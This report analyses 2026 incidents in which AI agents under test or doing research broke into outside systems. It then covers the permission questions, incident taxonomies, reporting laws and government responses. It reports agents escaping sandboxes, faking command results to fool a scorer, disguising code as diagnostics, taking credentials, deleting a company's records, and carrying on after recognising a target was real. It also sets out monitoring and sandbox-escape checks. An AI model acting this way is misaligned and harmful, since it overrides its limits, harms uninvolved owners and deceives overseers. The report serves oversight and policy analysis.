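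凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) gives a fuller account, based on the Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to commercial products that Anthropic uses from other companies. The agents reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and staff chats about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but not its AI code, its model weights or customers' conversations with its models.

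Nobody disputes the intent here, because Cathedral's staff chose the target and directed the agents at it. Without permission, their actions would look much more like a crime than any of the four main cases.

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not fully following the program's rules, failing to disclose everything it did inside the systems, and exaggerating what the findings mean for national security. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible, in line with best practice.

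Cathedral's claim to permission is weakest for the outside software. Anthropic could invite people to attack its own systems, but it couldn't consent on its suppliers' behalf, whatever its program rules allowed. Cathedral also needed the supplier's consent if the supplier hosted the product, though Anthropic's permission might have been enough if the product ran on Anthropic's own machines.

The claim about minimal data is also open to question, since PTES advises testers to leave data like salary details unopened. It could still be true if the researchers looked at only a few records to confirm what they had found. In Cathedral's favor, it told Anthropic about the intrusion, which ordinary intruders seldom do. However, 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged some of the activity. If Cathedral did hold back part of what it had done, that would be serious, because an owner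 can't clean up properly without knowing everywhere an intruder went.

The charge of exaggeration matters least. Researchers can act in good faith and still overrate their own discovery, and this one was apparently substantial. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Cathedral's commercial interest in the publicity doesn't settle much either, since bug bounty programs pay people to find security flaws.

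From what is public, Cathedral probably acted in good faith but may well have exceeded its permission. A federal prosecutor who followed the 2022 policy would have good reason to decline to prosecute, but a supplier could fairly complain that nobody had asked for its permission.

### The checklist and the two Claude tests

Anthropic and Irregular could give Claude permission to attack the practice range but nothing else. The terms of the two Claude tests were less detailed than the Coalfire contract, which itself caused a lot of trouble.

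| Requirement | Coalfire in Iowa | Similar-name and PyPI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Consent from whoever controls the system | From the courts, whose authority the county disputed | For the practice range only |
| Named scope | Five locations | A practice target, but no limits on where to look |
| Excluded third parties | None listed in county courthouses | None listed |
| Permitted methods | Lockpicking allowed, forcing doors banned | None prescribed or banned |
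| Contacts | Officials with phone numbers | Nobody for the model to ask during the run |
| Stopping | Testers waited for police after the alarm | No live monitor to end the run |
| Report | Full report to the client | Anthropic told the victims it could reach after a review in July |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the evaluator's side of the similar-name incident. Irregular usually checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but in this case the real domain was not widely known, and the check missed it. Irregular emphasizes that its instructions included the target's name and the internal addresses where the model would find it, and that nothing in them told the model to go outside those addresses. Anthropic emphasizes that the prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. Both accounts can be true, since the instructions identified the right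 target but didn't tell the model to leave other systems alone.

Human testers also sometimes have to find the target systems themselves, because some clients supply only the name of their organization, according to PTES. Testers therefore have to confirm who owns a system before they attack it. Claude Opus 4.7 did not do this. According to Anthropic's September assessment, it had also taken about 1,800 actions against the practice target before it found the real company, so it had already found the system it was supposed to attack.

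Evaluators could avoid such collisions by using web addresses that end in ".example" or ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet. But these addresses would make it obvious to the model that its target was fictional, and evaluators want realistic scenarios.

In the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the practice environment telling the fictional company's developers to install a package from PyPI, a public registry run by an outside party. It saw this as a way to gain access. A client that downloads software from a public registry can't authorize anyone to put malware there, just as it can't authorize an attack on its internet provider. A human tester might reasonably have concluded that the client's use of PyPI was relevant to the test, but would still have needed permission from the registry's operators and from everyone whose machines might install the package.

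### Was the model following its instructions?

Anthropic's July defense was that "the models did what their evaluation asked". This defense has some merit. A capture-the-flag exercise rewards players for finding routes that the organizers didn't mention, and Anthropic had told Claude that it couldn't reach the internet, so it had no obvious reason to ask which parts of the internet were off limits. Under NIST's guide, a tester who is unsure about the scope discusses it with the client, but Claude worked for hours with no human to consult.

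Those facts are a good reason to blame the people who designed the test, but they don't replace the owner's consent. Instructions that leave the scope open don't authorize testers to target everything, either. Under PTES, testers should be very careful about anything the scope doesn't explicitly cover, and should get a signed statement before taking on additional work. A professional who discovered that a supposed practice target was a live company with real users would be expected to stop and call someone. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real and carried on, so its instructions excuse it less than if it had never realized this.

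This defense doesn't apply to the Hugging Face agents, because their instructions ruled out every approach but one and so came close to proper rules of engagement.

### New conditions for evaluators

On August 31, Anthropic published conditions for every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and said it also follows them internally. Several of the conditions resemble items on the testers' checklist. Every prompt must state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. By default, the sandbox can connect only to the model and not to the internet, and evaluators must verify this before each evaluation.

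Before the real test begins, evaluators should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because in the similar-name incident and two of Anthropic's other cases, the models started looking elsewhere after they couldn't reach or solve their assigned target.

During a run, a monitor that has been given the test's scope has to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a human and ends the exercise. Ordinary security monitors are of little use in a hacking test because nearly everything looks like an attack. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and compares finding them to looking for a needle in "a highly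 suspicious haystack". A monitor with a list of permitted targets can check whether the target is on the list, which is easier than deciding whether the action looks malicious.

The monitor also helps because a model may stop following the written scope as it works. Mythos 5 obeyed a reminder of the rules much less often after only three more turns of its own activity, so evaluators can't assume that an instruction at the top of a prompt will still restrain a model many hours later.

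Irregular has also announced plans to document each exercise's setup more clearly with its customers, which might have prevented the misunderstanding about internet access. It wants to recheck fictional names before every run as well, because somebody may register a matching domain after the first check.

The conditions are looser for evaluations that need the internet to be realistic. Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. Halting the run would limit the harm to outsiders, but they still wouldn't have consented to it. The published conditions also set no deadline for telling an outside owner that a model has entered its systems, whereas human testers have to report critical flaws to their client as soon as they find them.

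The conditions apply to cyber evaluations, so they wouldn't have covered a research task like the one in the Medicare portal incident. An agent looking up a statistic has no scope document, since nobody expects it to need one. Anthropic plans to extend its guidance beyond evaluations, starting with partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

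## How incident classifications sort these events

A company that discovers its AI agent in a stranger's systems has to decide whom to tell and how quickly. Human testers report to their client under a contract, but an accidental victim has no such contract, so the duty to report often depends on how a classification scheme sorts the event. Security staff use these schemes to record break-ins, researchers to build databases of AI failures, and legislators to write reporting laws. Most of the schemes are older than the 2026 cases. Their designers had in mind a human intruder or an AI system that hurts people, and neither description fits well when an agent breaks into a server to look up a number.

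### Security schemes: NIST and VERIS

NIST's definition of an incident comes from US federal law. It covers any event that "without lawful authority" actually or imminently jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, as well as violations of law or security policy. The intruder's motive doesn't matter. All four main cases are incidents under this definition. An ordinary penetration test is not, because the owner has agreed to it.

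The international security standard ISO/IEC 27000 also defines an attack broadly, as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorization. The attempt doesn't have to be malicious or successful. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents that involve agents, adopts this definition.

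These definitions help a security team decide whether to respond, but they don't distinguish a criminal gang from a research agent. VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, was designed to record that kind of detail. Verizon's security researchers maintain it, and analysts use it to record who acted, what they did, and which assets they affected and how. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* refers the Australian state's agencies to VERIS for help choosing categories.

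VERIS's *Threat Actions* lists seven categories of action. Hacking means attempts to "intentionally access or harm information assets" without authorization by getting around security mechanisms. Misuse applies only to parties the organization trusts, such as employees and partners, who use their access for something they shouldn't. Error covers what people do incorrectly or inadvertently, such as misconfiguring a server, but not deliberate choices that turn out to be unwise.

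The Hugging Face intrusion is hacking, since the agents meant to get in and used stolen credentials and software flaws to do it. The similar-name incident is harder to classify because Claude Opus 4.7 meant to enter the company's database but assumed it had permission. If the definition of hacking requires intent to act without authorization, this wasn't hacking. It also wasn't misuse, because the company had never entrusted the model with anything, or error, because the model entered deliberately. That strict reading leaves the incident without a category. It is more natural to read "intentionally" as applying only to the access, as the court did in *Morris*, and then the incident is hacking.

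VERIS allows several actions in one incident, so the PyPI incident counts as both hacking, for entering the security company's live database, and malware, for publishing the package. The Medicare portal incident counts as hacking only if the agent got around a security mechanism. It probably did, and this is much the same issue as whether it reached restricted data under Australian law.

### Whose motive goes on the form?

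VERIS works less well when the analyst has to describe the intruder. *Actor Variables* (2014) lists the motives as espionage, fear, financial or personal gain, fun, grudge, ideology, convenience and helping with a different attack. An analyst can also choose "unknown", "other" or, for unintentional actions, "not applicable". The types of external actor include organized criminals, competitors, terrorists and relatives of an employee, but not software that acts on its own.

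In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents intended the break-in, so "not applicable" fits only OpenAI's staff, who didn't. "Convenience" is the closest label for an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut to a score, though it doesn't fit well. Most analysts would probably choose "other", which is accurate but doesn't help anyone who later wants to count such cases.

The same agents had taken over OpenAI's own package service in June. OpenAI would presumably record them as internal actors in that event. For internal actors, the form lists jobs such as cashier, security guard and system administrator, and includes a field for whether the actor had recently been passed over for promotion.

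These lists date from 2014, and the maintainers have revised VERIS since then. But the official VERIS repository's notes on version 1.3.2 and the changes planned for later versions don't mention AI actors. The main new feature under consideration is a way to record the order of events.

A related rule could leave the model as the only actor on record. According to VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014), a person whose only contribution was an error isn't a threat actor, such as an employee who misconfigures an application that somebody else then breaks into. By the same reasoning, Anthropic and Irregular, whose misunderstanding left the internet connection open, would not count as actors in the two Claude cases. But the example concerns the victim's own staff, so an analyst could fairly refuse to extend it to the companies that supplied the intruder.

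Even the division between people and programs is hard to apply to AI agents. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology*, which maps VERIS onto a catalog of attack techniques, describes malware as "automated activity" and hacking as "hands-on-keyboard activity". The Hugging Face agents' activity was all automated, but they typed commands, read the results and decided what to try next, as a human intruder would.

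### AI schemes: harm and near harm

Most AI incident schemes begin with an event's consequences. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to property, communities or the environment, or a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

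Neither definition depends on permission or intent. There is no exemption for tests, because testing a model is part of developing it.

The similar-name incident best fits the OECD's definition of an incident, because the model deleted a company's records. The Hugging Face intrusion probably fits too, given the copied private code and the cost of rebuilding machines. The PyPI incident is arguable, because it is unclear whether reading a live database without changing it harms property. The Medicare portal incident had even smaller known consequences, so it looks more like a hazard, as do the AI Security Institute's 19 failed attempts. A security specialist may find it odd to class the Medicare case as a hazard rather than an incident, because the agent ran commands on a government server, which is a real break-in.

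The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, avoids this problem by accepting any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment if an AI system is implicated. It already includes the Medicare case, and the other three would also qualify. Such a broad criterion suits a public collection, where an unnecessary entry does little harm, but it would be a poor basis for a legal duty.

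Sidhu and colleagues explain that the database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and that none has been applied to every entry. One of them, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, classifies causes by entity, intentionality and timing. That is an improvement on a list of human motives, but a single entry for intent can't describe the Hugging Face intrusion, which was intentional if the entity is the agents and unintentional if it is OpenAI.

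Two databases could also describe these events accurately and still disagree about how many there were. Sidhu and colleagues ask when one incident ends and another begins, and whether a repeated failure counts once or many times. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and Anthropic counts them as one incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they also used accounts on four other services.

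### Proposals written for agents

The registry that Kumar and colleagues published in September 2026 handles the four cases better than older schemes because it separates several facts that they tend to combine. One field records whether the agent acted, was itself the target, or only produced output that a human acted on. Others record how much independence the agent exercised in the event, regardless of how the product was marketed, and whether a real party suffered a real consequence. Another records how the event came to light, with four possible values: an attack or attempt in the wild, a responsibly disclosed flaw, a research demonstration, or a "safety failure", in which no adversary triggered the event.

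All four main cases would count as agent-acted safety failures. Although the testers told their models to attack something, the testers weren't the victims' adversaries. An analyst working from Hugging Face's first announcement would have recorded an attack in the wild on July 16, then reclassified it as a safety failure on July 21. The entries for who acted and what harm resulted would have stayed the same. This is a sensible way to handle new information about who was behind a break-in.

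Harm also counts in this scheme when it happens during a test. Kumar and colleagues record real consequences in three of the 86 research demonstrations in the catalog. In one, an attacker's code ran on the machines of 16 users who hadn't consented. This resembles the case of Claude Mythos 5's package, which ran on 15 systems.

The registry's authors marked 113 of the 487 records as debatable on the question of who acted. They left the agent's authority out of their main analysis because public sources seldom give enough detail about it. The data therefore largely lack the fact that matters most in law, which is whether someone entitled to give permission had done so. The authors disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

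Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on input from 23 experts, propose much more detailed reports that would include the agent's tools, memory, actual and potential autonomy, and communication with other agents. Details of that communication would have been valuable to OpenAI's responders in June because the agents had a message board.

The proposal by Pustozerova and colleagues is mainly for agents that somebody has attacked. Conventional security reporting assumes that a malicious actor exploits a system and that the system's operator is the victim. In the 2026 cases, the operator's own system carried out the intrusion. Pustozerova and colleagues mention the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as examples of a different kind of case, in which the AI caused the incident, and suggest that their way of describing an agent could also be used for such cases.

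They also warn that records may be gone before anyone recognizes a slow compromise. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have missed a similar one.

### "Serious incident" in the European Union

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 gives the provider two days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest.

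Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes uses such as hiring and medical devices. The article took effect on August 2, 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that amendments have postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. None of the agents in the four cases was doing a job that obviously belongs in this category, and none is known to have caused harm on the required scale.

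The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant. It is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Under Commitment 9, companies report serious incidents involving the most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office. The reporting timetable includes serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that the Act's own definition doesn't mention and that covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. Companies have five days to file an initial report of such a breach after learning that their model was involved.

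This threshold fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than the other legal thresholds here. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, so an initial report would have been due by July 25. The two Claude cases are less certain because the code's application depends heavily on how "serious" is interpreted. The Medicare case would be a weak candidate on the facts OpenAI has published, though that might change if the retrieved credentials opened other systems.

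Article 2 of the Act also exempts research, testing and development activity that takes place before a model goes on the market, which could exclude the test cases altogether. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion, so it could argue that all its testing of that model falls outside the Act. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, whereas OpenAI planned a laboratory test that reached the real world anyway. The exemption probably wasn't written with such a case in mind, and OpenAI's argument is weaker for models that were already on sale.

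### "Critical safety incident" in California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

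Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

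The definition of catastrophic risk comes close to describing the Hugging Face intrusion. It includes a model that evades its developer's control or that engages, with no meaningful human oversight, in conduct that "is either a cyberattack" or would be a serious crime if a human did it. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to a bill analysis for the California State Assembly, a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage. Hugging Face's losses were far below $1 billion.

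The deception category is the only one that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face intrusion, because it doesn't require any injury. It exempts behavior in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test designed to elicit software exploitation, so the exemption probably doesn't cover OpenAI.

OpenAI would have better arguments for not reporting the agents' other actions. The agents escaped the sandbox by exploiting flaws, which isn't obviously a deceptive technique. They faked command results only to fool an automated scorer, which measures a model's performance rather than controlling it. They also disguised code as routine diagnostics, but that was meant to fool Hugging Face, and the law covers only deception of the developer. A cautious company might report these actions anyway, but it could make a reasonable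 case for not doing so.

The public may never find out whether a company reported, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must publish anonymous, combined information every year from January 2027. Large developers must also send the office a summary, usually every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Those assessments could cover an intrusion that isn't itself reportable.

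New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the final text, which copies California's definition and its exemption for tests. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. The reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to notify a new office in the Department of Financial Services, starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one did. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

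Both states considered broader wording. Late amendments to California's bill added the requirement that a loss of control cause death or bodily injury, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Without that requirement, the Hugging Face intrusion would have been a strong candidate for a report. An earlier text from the New York State Senate covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior" that its user hadn't requested, if the behavior gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording could plausibly have applied to all four cases, even the Medicare portal incident.

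### CIRCIA and the victim's report

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) puts the duty to report on the victim. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to notify the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of discovering a "covered cyber incident", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). The duty begins only when CISA issues a final rule, which was still pending in September 2026.

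CIRCIA excludes events caused in good faith in response to a specific request from the system's owner or operator. Penetration testers work under the same rule, which rightly lets the owner or operator decide whether a test is exempt. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests wouldn't qualify, because Hugging Face and the other victims hadn't requested them. SB 53's exemption depends instead on what the evaluator designed the test to do.

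Under the proposed rule, a covered incident must have a substantial effect, such as a major loss of confidentiality or a disruption of business. Unauthorized access through a compromised supplier can also be enough. The intruder's motive doesn't matter, so Hugging Face could have filed a report on July 16 without knowing whose agent it was.

It is less clear whether Hugging Face would have had to report the incident. According to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), the rule would cover companies in critical sectors that exceed a size limit or meet criteria specific to their sector. Many participants in CISA's public meetings wanted to drop the size test. It is also unclear whether the law applies to organizations outside the United States, though it is very unlikely to cover an Australian government agency.

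### The four cases under each scheme

The table applies each definition to the facts known by early December 2026. For laws not yet in force, it gives the result as if they had been.

| Scheme | What decides the result | Hugging Face | Similar-name | PyPI | Medicare | Report to whom, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Lawful authority | Incident | Incident | Incident | Incident | Definition only |
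| VERIS | Intentional access past a security mechanism | Hacking | Hacking, on the natural reading | Hacking and malware | Probably hacking | Voluntary record |
| OECD | Actual harm | Probably incident | Incident | Arguable | Probably hazard | Definition only |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm | Incident | Incident | Incident | Incident | Voluntary, public |
| Agent Incident Registry | Whether an adversary supplied the trigger | Safety failure | Safety failure | Safety failure | Safety failure | Researchers collect cases |
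| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk system and severe harm | No | No | No | No | National authority, or AI Office for some systems; 2 to 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, unless the research exemption applies | Possibly | Possibly | Doubtful | AI Office, 5 days |
| California SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophe or deception of the developer | Arguable, on deception only | No | No | No | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days |
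| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Arguable, on deception only | No | No | No | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours, from 2027 |
| US CIRCIA | Covered victim and substantial effect | Uncertain | Unknown victim | Unknown victim | Almost certainly not | CISA, 72 hours, after the final rule |

The voluntary schemes cover nearly all of these events, but no mandatory duty in the table clearly applies to any of the four cases. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may impose their own duties.

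### What falls between the schemes

VERIS includes motive because it helps defenders predict what an intruder will do. A defender who knows that an intruder wants money can guess that ransom demands may follow, and one who faces a spy will look for quiet, long-term access. An agent's task could be just as useful to know. If Hugging Face's staff had known on July 13 that the intruder wanted answers to a security test, they could have checked the related datasets first. VERIS could fix much of this by adding AI agents to its list of actors, with separate fields for the agent's task and what its operator intended, since the two would often differ.

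Changing the legal thresholds is more contentious. They are high partly because agencies have limited time to read reports. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) records complaints that the proposed CIRCIA definition would flood the agency with reports of low-impact incidents. AI developers could also generate a very large number of reports. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organizations by early October, and agents send so many failed requests that requiring a report for each one would be absurd.

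But damage is a poor measure of what an intrusion reveals about a model. The Medicare agent did little harm because it was looking for a statistic. If it had been looking for something that only patient records could answer, the result might have been much worse. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Kumar and colleagues note that in aviation, NASA combines voluntary reports of the same event into one record. A similar arrangement could let AI developers submit failed attempts in batches and keep the short deadlines for cases where an agent got into someone's system.

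Reporting deadlines would have made a difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had written up the access by August 12. If the event had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed around August 15, the EU code's five-day deadline on August 17, and California's 15-day deadline on August 27. Services Australia did not receive OpenAI's email until September 10.

Even a timely report might not have reached Services Australia. Reports under the EU, California and New York rules go to regulators in those places. None of the incident duties described here requires the developer to tell the owner of the system its agent entered. CIRCIA relies on the victim to discover the incident, which Services Australia and the companies that Claude entered had not done.

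## How governments responded

No mandatory reporting rule clearly covered the four main cases, so governments had few set procedures for responding. They could send a case to the police, question the companies through a regulator, write new law or leave the repairs to the developers. What officials called an event did not reliably predict which they chose. Politicians who used nearly the same words wanted quite different things, and the Australian government described one event in several ways on the same day.

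### Australia's announcement

Australian Prime Minister Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a government website and gained "unauthorised access" to the Medicare portal, according to the official transcript (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Otherwise he mostly called the event an "incident". He didn't use the word "hack" in his opening statement, although headlines reported that he had revealed one.

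Australia's prime minister had already complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by phone. He set up a task force led by his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, that included the country's cyber intelligence agency and its AI Safety Institute, and he referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI. He also sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offense and whether to refer the case to the Australian Federal Police.

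Later that day in Canberra, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, tried to reassure people by calling the impact "relatively minor" and saying that the system had not been "in any way compromised" (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). He also said the task force would investigate whether the breach was illegal. Within days, OpenAI admitted that its model had run commands on the server and taken credentials, which made his claim about the system look doubtful.

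PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the task force, published the same day, uses a third vocabulary. It attributes the "cyber incident" to "mis-aligned activity" by an OpenAI model that was doing online research. "Misaligned" comes from AI safety research and implies a fault in the model more than a crime by anyone. But the milder wording did not rule out the use of criminal law, because the same document told the reviewers to consider whether existing offenses, penalties and enforcement were adequate.

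The government was also cooperating with the company it might prosecute. *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (The Queenslander, September 29, 2026) reported that ministers would pursue criminal charges if possible but had not worked out who was legally responsible. OpenAI had just apologized, announced an Australian task force of its own and offered to support government work with credits from a $1 billion fund. Albanese called the company "constructive and open".

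### The review's recommendations

On November 10, the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It initially withheld the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, but has since published it.

In its executive summary, PM&C calls the event an "incident", as distinct from "malicious cyber activity". It says the government started slowly because officials were unsure whether the incident was new in kind, so they didn't consider its wider policy and legal implications early on. The documents tabled in parliament support this. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard about OpenAI's email only after nine days. By then, some government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first.

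The first two recommendations treat AI companies as partners rather than attackers. PM&C wants the government to engage with OpenAI's task force, explore placing officials inside AI companies, and encourage those companies to do research in Australia. It reasons that developers can see more of what their models do than anyone else can, so the government needs their help to get early warning. It adds that developers face commercial pressure to move quickly, and that regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety.

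Recommendation 3 is that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". This is much broader than a duty to report attacks. It could cover an Australian incident similar to the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. Recommendation 4 extends to near misses, which could include the agent's failed attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

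Bot Mutiny, which reproduces the wording of several recommendations, notes that the fourth also suggests protecting companies that make such disclosures, with rules like Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information that companies volunteer about a cyber incident. The idea is sensible, since a company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it will have its lawyers write the report, which will delay it. But the more protection a report has, the less useful it is to prosecutors, and the review also recommends tougher criminal law.

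### A "failure to prevent" offense

Recommendation 8 of the review lists two options for officials to explore, separately or together. One is criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of AI regulations. The other is a standalone offense for a company that develops a model which "engages in harmful conduct", if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

The second option avoids the main obstacle to a prosecution under present law, which is having to prove that someone at OpenAI meant to enter the Medicare server or knew that its agent was there. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the model behaved harmfully and that the company's precautions were poor. Australia has applied a similar rule to foreign bribery since 2024. The Hawley-Murphy bill in the US Senate would also make poor safeguards central to a developer's liability.

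The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, explained the aim by comparing AI to firearms. He says in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison suits a company testing how well a model can hack, because the company knows roughly what the danger is. It fits the Medicare case less well, since OpenAI had asked for a spending figure and the danger was less obvious.

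It is unclear whether the offense would have covered the Medicare case, because the recommendation doesn't define "harmful conduct". The model's conduct qualifies if reading internal files and credentials is harmful in itself. But if harm means a consequence for somebody, prosecutors would have trouble, since Albanese described the direct implications as "minor". When reporters asked him whether the June events would have breached the proposed laws, he didn't answer directly.

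OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident, according to the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny. Albanese avoided a question about whether this was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law. Officials may have decided that the agent never reached restricted data, that no person had the required knowledge, or that a prosecution wasn't worthwhile. The reason matters for the reform, because a failure-to-prevent offense would fix a problem with proving knowledge but not a gap in the definition of restricted data.

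The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. The proposed offense, as worded, might not satisfy him because it applies to the company, which a court can't imprison.

The government's firmer plans are to create an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and to introduce legislation in 2027. Companies could have to maintain security controls during development as well as after release, allow independent evaluation of their models, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. The requirement for controls during development would matter for all four main cases, since each happened during a developer's own tests or research.

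### The kill switch bill

In the United States, the first legislative response came on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to the sponsors' announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). In certain emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

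News coverage tied the bill closely to the intrusion. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) opens with the headline that a rogue AI had hacked Hugging Face and Congress now wanted a kill switch. But the sponsors had probably drafted much of the bill before they knew whose agents were involved, since two days is very little time to write a bipartisan bill.

A kill switch would not have helped Hugging Face much. OpenAI could already stop its own evaluation, but didn't do so in time because staff had not connected the warnings they had with an attack on another company. The department would have had the same difficulty, since between July 16 and July 20 Hugging Face didn't know whose model had got in, and nobody could have told the department which company to order to stop. By then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for days. A kill switch would be more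 useful against a model that is still causing harm after its developer has been identified, particularly if the developer refuses to act.

The sponsors describe the bill as a response to "catastrophic harm". None of the four cases came near that, so they served more as a warning of the harm the bill is meant to address than as examples of what it would cover.

### The Senate hearing on "rogue" AI

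By September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had got into outside systems, and Senator Hawley had opened a congressional investigation. On September 30, he chaired a subcommittee hearing on the national security risks of what he called "rogue" AI.

Hawley talked about hacking, but he based his case for liability on how an agent is made. In remarks quoted by Roll Call, he called an agent "a product" and said that if a company makes it recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. His argument doesn't depend on whether an intrusion was an attack, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product, such as a faulty brake, without having meant anyone harm.

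Most Republicans on the subcommittee were less interested in liability. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasized competition with China, while Ashley Moody asked about incident reporting and information sharing. Democrats wanted mandatory standards. Andy Kim doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough, and Richard Blumenthal promoted a bill he and Hawley had sponsored that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". That term includes loss of control and significant damage to civil liberties or the labor market, so it is even broader than the Australian wording.

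The witnesses suggested other routes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, wanted evaluators inside companies during development and a requirement to preserve agents' written reasoning. Without those records, investigators could reconstruct what the Hugging Face agents did but learn little about what they understood. Paul Ohm pointed to existing powers, including state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, which would let a victim or regulator act without proving that the company intended a break-in.

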